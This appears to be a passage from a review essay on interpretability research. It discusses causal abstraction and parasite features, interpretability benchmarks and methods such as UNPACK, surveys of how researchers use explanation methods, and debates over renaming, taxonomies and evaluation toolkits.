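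An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would hope if the maps captured something real about the model. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the preference. They advise the restriction only where there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers must weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, a trade-off that earlier work on probes never resolved.

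Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle in the philosophy of mind that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They hold that even a complicated map gives real control over the network, because it specifies which intervention has which effect. The network therefore implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but to be a good explanation, the algorithm should also predict behaviour on inputs that nobody used to fit the map. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

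This reply is convincing, and the failure on new names supports it. But accepting it means giving up part of the 2023 paper's account, which defines when an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network in terms of matching interventions. If faithfulness also requires generalisation, matching interventions are only the first step.

A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second, n, alone determines the verb's number, which is plural if n is positive. "The man" then gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. An invertible linear map lets us describe the same states with g and n − g instead. Copying g = 1 from the woman's sentence and keeping n − g = 0 from the man's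 gives n = 1, so the network continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", and gender appears to control the verb's number.

The new coordinates link a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough. A suitable rotation exists only under stricter conditions. In the example above, no rotation can raise n above 0, the boundary between singular and plural.

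They found parasite features in real models using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia-1B, these maps produced the nonsensical link between gender and verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps appeared to locate the carry in two-digit addition. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

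To check whether the model used this carry feature, they removed the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is about two and a half times that spread, so the subspace may play a small part, but it is not where the model stores the carry. They also moved hidden states around the subspace and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In the same test on subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, each input already lay in the region that produced its output.

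Sutter and colleagues credit the earlier conclusion that several algorithms can fit one network to Méloux and others' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Parasite features show that even a single, stable alignment can be spurious. Restricting the map therefore helps but is not enough. Researchers also need tests on new inputs and evidence that the model uses the feature without intervention.

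### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The carry task comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The other compares methods for locating a proposed algorithm's variable in the model. Attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at locating variables, where sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

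The second track takes both the proposed algorithm and the test by swaps from causal abstraction. Geiger is also one of the benchmark's authors. This makes the track a stronger case of a framework producing an evaluation than sensitivity-n, whose definition did not depend on the modified gradient. The circuit track needs only a way to remove or patch components, which researchers were doing before anyone proposed a common theory.

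The benchmark treats the carry as a variable that a model might plausibly use, but rotations failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible maps would have scored well by finding a parasite feature. So a better score on this track is evidence of a better method only if the competing methods use similarly flexible maps or the higher-scoring method also passes a test like the removal experiment.

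### Four proposals from 2026

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes the broadest claim, that explaining AI is really a causal problem. A 2023 review, *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, had already identified a view on which causality comes before explanation. Karimi adds two theorems covering six kinds of question about the data, the model and its individual decisions. The first states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and the second that it is necessary.

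Both the sufficiency and necessity results follow almost directly from the set-up. Karimi defines an accurate answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, which makes that model sufficient. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must answer at least one incorrectly. Karimi replies that this is an ideal to aim for, like the best possible classifier in statistics, rather than a tautology. The ideal does little for questions about the network itself, because the network's weights and activations already form a complete causal model, as Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2023, and people still don't understand it. Karimi accepts that such a model needs translating into concepts at a useful level, but researchers already had that problem. The paper supports its case with argument, not experiments,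 and by the standard used here it relabels the problem. It does helpfully separate questions about the world, such as "Why are most successful applicants male?", from questions about the model, such as those about feature weights. The dispute over marginal and conditional removal arose partly because people mixed the two. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also lists a more modest use of explanations, as hints about which experiments are worth doing.

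In May 2026, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, approached the problem through category theory, the mathematics of how structures compose. They separate a model's wiring from what its parts compute, and require an explanation of the parts to agree with an explanation of the behaviour. Among explanations that are faithful enough, the best is the one with the shortest description. The total cost is

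length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model

This could address the triviality problem, since a map that works as a lookup table would take a very long description. The idea isn't entirely new. As Sutter and colleagues note, Voita and Titov applied description length to probes in 2020. The length depends on the reader's language and knowledge, so Gauderis and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that a computer can minimise.

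Gauderis and colleagues require each component to be recoverable from its explanation within a tolerance, and state that this ensures faithfulness for the whole model. This is true when recovery is exact, but small errors can grow. If ten components in a row each double their input and each explanation is off by 0.01, the final error can exceed 10. They offer the framework as a blueprint for automating explanations, and its value will depend on whether someone builds a working search from it.

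Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use causal abstraction to address a narrower, testable question, which is whether two models solve a task in the same way. They don't first specify what that way is. Their algorithm makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether each variant's activations are more similar to its original's than to the other model's. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if the variants are equally close to both models and near 0 if they are always closer to their own original.

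The first experiment used 600 small transformers, each built to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10 by one of six known procedures. Four of the procedures sort the numbers and two count them. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

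If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. That would be a new consequence of causal abstraction, since the method depends on causal abstraction's definition of when a model implements an algorithm. But this would save less work than it seems to, because Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside the circuit to make the IOI variants, and they took this from earlier studies of the same models.

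*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents the proposal with the most direct tests. It uses one graph to show which components feed which, by what routes, and which input words mattered. Each component of a transformer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Chen and colleagues observe that attention heads and MLP layers both compute a set of weights and use them to add up a set of vectors. If we hold these weights at their values from one run, the output becomes a plain sum, and we can trace credit for it back through the components in proportion to their contributions. The method, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients.

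Fixing the non-linear part and dividing up the rest resembles LRP. Chen and colleagues criticise LRP's many rules because they lead to different scores, but their own method, UNPACK, also leaves some choices open. For example, it splits credit equally among the three branches through which an attention head receives information (queries, keys and values). Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable when they vary such choices.

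They tested the three kinds of answer separately, with the same settings throughout.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which components feed which? | Remove a component's input to later layers and measure the loss in prediction quality | Rank correlation within layers of 0.72 to 0.96, for Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
| By what routes? | Compare with the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small | The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better |
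| Which words mattered? | Alter input words and measure the change in output | Passed the same test as AttnLRP and other dedicated methods |

The correlations are high, but we should expect some agreement from size alone, because both quantities grow with the size of the vector that a component writes. The second result is more specific, in that UNPACK also recovered the branch that each connection in the IOI circuit uses. Wang and colleagues had named these branches when they established the circuit by patching single paths. For the heads that copy the right name to the output, UNPACK ranked the expected source first on the query branch but only tenth on the key branch.

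UNPACK improves on separate tools because one calculation gives scores that researchers can compare across words, components and routes. But a component's credit can differ from its causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. Chen and colleagues could identify them only by comparing IOI prompts with matched prompts that lacked the repeated name. On the matched prompts, components of the known circuit in the early and middle layers appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of the first-layer components hardly changed. UNPACK calculates its scores without a second prompt, but researchers still need one to tell which components matter for the task.

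## What publication counts and user surveys show about convergence

Two surveys published in 2026 found little sign that interpretability researchers now share definitions and tests, or that fewer of them publish near-duplicates of existing methods. We would expect both if the earlier frameworks had consolidated the field. However, neither survey can show how the field would look without those frameworks.

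### The survey of 617 papers

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues ran both surveys for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026). For the first, they searched the abstracts of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "interpretability". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The stated period is 2023–2024, but the results include ICLR 2025 and leave out ICLR 2023.

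New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the papers. Only 11% formally defined "explanation" or "interpretability", 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, and 11% included a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness. About 20% emphasised theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory usually dealt with side issues.

To check the language model, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the rare answers. If the language model wrongly reported a formal definition in one of every ten papers that lacked one, those mistakes would account for almost all of the 11%. The 77% is safer, because a clear majority would remain even if the error rate were 12% and every error had inflated the figure.

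But the 77% includes new kinds of interpretable model, which are not near-duplicates of attribution methods such as SHAP. In the same survey, half of the papers mainly studied models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter mainly studied explanations of already trained black-box models, the subject of most unifying frameworks. The survey also did not compare the 77% with figures for other branches of machine learning, where most conference papers may propose new methods too.

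The table compares each conference's results with its results a year later, which gives a rough test of whether the field is converging.

| Share of papers that claim to | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 75% to 80% | 76% to 75% | 75% to 80% |
| Give a formal definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% |
| Propose a new metric | 19% to 16% | 13% to 15% | 16% to 24% |
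| Compare with existing methods | 74% to 69% | 82% to 74% | 70% to 77% |

Formal definitions did not become more common at any of the three conferences, but the changes are small for samples of this size. The reported percentages imply that ICML 2023 contributed only about 38 papers, so its 16% is six papers. One year is also a short time for a field to settle its definitions. A smaller check of two 2025 conferences found formal definitions even less often, in 0% of CVPR (computer vision) papers and 4% of ACL (language) papers.

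### The survey of 34 users

For the second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Twenty-four were academics and only six worked in industry, so the results are better evidence about research than about commercial practice.

Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method. The 24 respondents who used it (70.6%) named 16 different techniques, so even the most common technique can have had at most nine mentions. Respondents could give several reasons for picking a particular method, and 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research backing.

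Respondents' ways of checking explanations varied as much as the methods they used. Comparison with expert knowledge was the most common (44.1%), followed by sanity checks (38.2%) and quantitative metrics (35.3%), while 23.5% had not checked their explanations. Not knowing how to check was one of the two most common difficulties, reported by 44.1%, and 23.5% had not known which method to choose. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part.

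A list of names overstates the variety, because some of the methods produce the same results. Two people who answer "LRP" and "gradient × input" may have computed the same scores on a ReLU network. The questionnaire also had no question about whether respondents had heard of any framework. The answers do suggest that software and habit influence the choice of method more than theory does. That would fit the history of SHAP, which spread along with its Python library.

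### What the counts leave open

Without the frameworks, there might have been 40 attribution techniques in use instead of 16, or the same 16, and we can't rerun the past decade to find out. The field also grew quickly. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, reports that a Web of Science search for "Interpretable Machine Learning" found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. With so many newcomers, the share of papers proposing new methods could stay high even if every framework had helped the people who read it.

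Researchers have also moved between topics. Of the 617 papers, 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution. Papers on attribution might become less common because the frameworks settled some questions about it or because the topic went out of fashion, and a survey of one short period can't show which.

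Counting papers by label is also unreliable. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns work from biology and physics, but adding "neural networks" to the search misses researchers who do such work under another name. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the 2026 surveys, Srinivas (2026) concedes that a paper counted as interpretability research simply because it was labeled that way.

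Citations are no better as a measure of use. For *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two language-processing conferences. Other researchers cited the influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. A framework could collect many background citations without changing anyone's experiments. A better test would be to count how many new attribution papers from each year since 2016 state their baseline, removal rule and neighbourhood, the choices the frameworks identified.

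Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. When asked what the field lacked, 25% of those who answered mentioned a big picture or unified understanding, and 10% mentioned agreement on reliable methods. Mosbach and colleagues explain big-picture work as the search for general truths about models, and one respondent complained of too much attention to "interesting individual behaviors". Attribution frameworks had been appearing for eight years by then, but they describe methods rather than models. Even a perfect one would not have met this demand, so the 25% figure is poor evidence that they failed.

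### The charge of renaming

Frameworks restate known methods in one vocabulary. A new group can instead divide a field by giving old ideas new names. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper (2023) accused interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety of doing this. Casper had heard members of that community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature.

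The main example is superposition. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues described networks whose neurons mix several factors as "entangled", and a large literature on disentanglement followed. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote about "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition" with only a passing mention of that literature. Casper argues that the two groups studied the same problem under different names. Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" to describe the vectors of ambiguous words, in work that first appeared in 2016.

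Entanglement and superposition are not quite synonyms. A rotation can separate some entangled neurons, such as a pair that hold p + q and p − q, but it can't separate features in superposition, because they outnumber the neurons. Superposition is a narrower claim with different consequences, such as dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. But the idea was not new either. Casper notes that Simon Thorpe discussed codes with more concepts than dimensions in 1989, under the name "distributed coding".

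Casper's second example is contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that trains a classifier on a model's activations for paired true and false statements. Casper would call it contrastive probing, and points out that the paper did not discuss earlier work on probes. The third, weaker example is that explaining a network as a set of circuits amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. Casper says textbooks on program synthesis already explain why it scales badly. One commenter on Casper's post replied that this might be a good reason to read those textbooks, but that calling it reinvention was "far too strong". Another pointed to a case closer to the frameworks in this history. Safety researchers had developed causal scrubbing, a way of testing hypotheses about circuits, apparently without paying much attention to the work of Geiger and others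 on causal abstraction.

A third commenter argued that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. Casper accepted that it can be productive, but maintained that with superposition it had caused "generational confusion and insularity". There is some evidence for both views. Mosbach and colleagues found that many influential papers had introduced new metaphors, such as the "residual stream" of a transformer, and survey respondents valued work that changed how they thought about models. A new name does the most harm when nobody links it to the old one, because a search for either term then misses the work that uses the other.

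Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the origins of the split in *Mechanistic?*. In 2020, most interpretability research concerned images and heatmaps, and Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmap methods. The approach was new in computer vision. But when mechanistic researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that had studied neurons, attention and probes for years and had held its own workshop since 2018. They published mainly on blogs and forums, so many researchers in each group didn't know what the other group was doing.

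The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Strictly, it describes research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network. More loosely, it covers any study of a network's internals. It can also mean work by members of the community that grew up around Olah's project, or all interpretability research. Some of the resulting classifications make little sense. One popular guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a model-editing method that uses activation patching. Gradient-based attribution, which the term was coined to exclude, has since come back into use under the name attribution patching.

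Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an example of how the isolation may have hurt research. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Anyone who knew those papers had reason to compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines from the start. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones.

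The groups have since moved closer together. Casper and Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, both helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint agenda with many co-authors.

### Incentives and the growth of taxonomies

Saphra and Wiegreffe say older research groups adopted the newer label because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and charities had given millions of dollars for it. They regard the newcomers' energy and money as good for the field. But a label that attracts students and grants will spread whether or not it describes the work well.

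Nobody seems to have measured whether unifying frameworks bring similar rewards, but researchers have clear reasons to write one. The methods to be unified are already published, the proofs are often short, and a table of special cases makes the contribution easy to see. People who use any of the methods in the table might cite the paper, and later authors can cite it to cover a dozen methods in one sentence. A framework with these attractions can still be substantive, as SHAP and causal abstraction were when they led to new methods. But researchers would probably keep producing frameworks even if few of them had any consequences.

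Taxonomies, which sort methods into classes without deriving them from a formula, are even easier to produce. By 2022 there were so many that *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) reviewed eleven papers on them, all from 2019 to 2021. Speith knew of six from 2021 alone. The taxonomies sorted methods by how they work, by what they produce, by abstract properties such as local or global scope, or by a mixture of these.

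The taxonomies often classified the same method differently. Different authors called LIME a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification or a measure of feature importance. McDermid and colleagues (2021) classed DeepLIFT as based on perturbations and integrated gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller (2019) put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure.

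This is a small but direct test of consolidation. Ancona and colleagues had shown in 2017 that both methods multiply an input difference by an averaged slope. Either classification is defensible, because both methods also compare the input with a baseline, but anyone working from the shared formula would have little reason to separate the two methods. The equivalence had not changed how experts organised the field, at least in these two taxonomies.

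Speith then proposed another taxonomy that combined the four approaches. Speith recognised that this might not solve the problem, and also suggested a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. New taxonomies have continued to appear since. *Unboxing the Black Box*, for example, credits an earlier review of mechanistic interpretability with a "unified taxonomy" and then offers its own.

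### Shared evaluation toolkits

Researchers could instead agree on tests without settling on a theory. Quantus, a Python library that Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, collects published metrics, including sensitivity-n and the randomisation tests, so that researchers can run the same code on their own models. OpenXAI, released the same year by a group that included Himabindu Lakkaraju, added datasets, trained models and public leaderboards. *Do We Need Another Explainable AI Method?* (2022) selected non-redundant tests from the literature, grouped them into five categories and combined the results into a single score for each method.

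Unlike frameworks, toolkits provide shared code that reveals when researchers measure the same property differently. For example, two groups that both report "faithfulness" may have removed different numbers of pixels or replaced them with different values. Shared code also saves researchers from inventing a metric along with each method, which makes it harder to pick a test that favors the method.

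But someone still has to decide which metrics matter. OpenXAI has metrics that compare an explanation with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which favours slopes over contributions, as Han and colleagues' recovery criterion does. Covert and colleagues found that deletion tests are biased too. A leaderboard can therefore lead researchers to agree on a ranking without agreeing on what it measures.

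The table of conference papers shows no clear sign yet that the toolkits have ended the search for new metrics. Only 35.3% of the 34 users had applied any quantitative metric, and the survey didn't cover where it came from. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common measure of progress. But people had labelled every ImageNet picture with the correct answer, while the correct explanation of a large model is rarely known, except in artificial cases such as networks with planted features.

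### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, question whether benchmarks could settle the matter at all. They compare choosing between explanation methods to choosing between the mean and the median. People learn what each one measures, for example that a few billionaires raise the mean income but hardly affect the median, and choose the one that answers their question. They don't run a contest on sample datasets to find out which is better.

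They define a statistic of a function as a rule

F(f, D, x) → a list of numbers

where f is the model, D a distribution of data and x an input. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient all fit, and so do a model's error rate and measures of fairness. (LRP needs a small extension because its scores depend on how the network is built.) As a unifying framework this would be nearly empty, since almost any calculation on a model qualifies. Bordt and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that a method belongs to the class whether or not it is useful, and that the real work is to show what question its numbers answer.

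They describe two ways of doing that, convergence and derivation. In convergence, several attempts to define an idea turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, logicians proved that three very different definitions of a computable function cover the same functions, which is strong evidence that the definitions capture the intuitive idea. In derivation, someone argues that a definition should have certain properties and then proves that only one definition has them all.

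Attribution researchers have produced both equivalence proofs and uniqueness theorems. The equivalence proofs are limited evidence of convergence because they mostly hold for linear models or special networks, and the methods differ elsewhere. The uniqueness theorems derive methods from axioms, but different axioms lead to different methods. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are each the only method that satisfies its own list. Bordt and colleagues call the result "divergence" and conclude from the disagreement between methods that they can't all be formalising the same idea of importance. That follows, but individual methods can still have a clear meaning. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to a feature, and occlusion measures the effect of replacing one.

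If they are right, the number of methods is a poor measure of a field's health. Statistics has many averages and tests, and few people would want to merge them. Knowledge of which question each method answers should converge, and here the 34 users' responses are more worrying, since many didn't know how to choose a method or check its results. Bordt and colleagues also warn that scientists still misread p-values, despite a clear definition and a century of teaching, so explanation methods will need trained users even if the meaning of those methods becomes clear.

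### Methods before theory

It may also be too early to expect convergence. Deep learning grew from methods that worked long before anyone could explain them, and interpretability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject this view. They argue that deep learning researchers could drop bad ideas without a theory because every improvement showed up as better predictions on agreed benchmarks. Interpretability has no such signal, they say, and more methods would add to the confusion.

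The reply is strongest for heatmaps, because a method can produce a convincing one even if its output doesn't depend on the model. It is weaker where researchers can check an explanation's predictions. For example, they could improve attribution patching because they could compare its estimates with the true effects of patching. Where such tests exist, building methods first has worked reasonably well.

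Moshkovitz and colleagues also discuss the objection that if many existing methods are broken, a theory that generalises them may preserve their faults, and it might be better to drop them and try something new. Deep Taylor decomposition, which researchers long cited in support of LRP, is an example. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that by "foundations" they mean clear goals and tests that future methods must meet, as well as theorems about existing methods. Most of the unifying frameworks since 2016 consist of such theorems, so they would do little to fill the gap that the two surveys describe.
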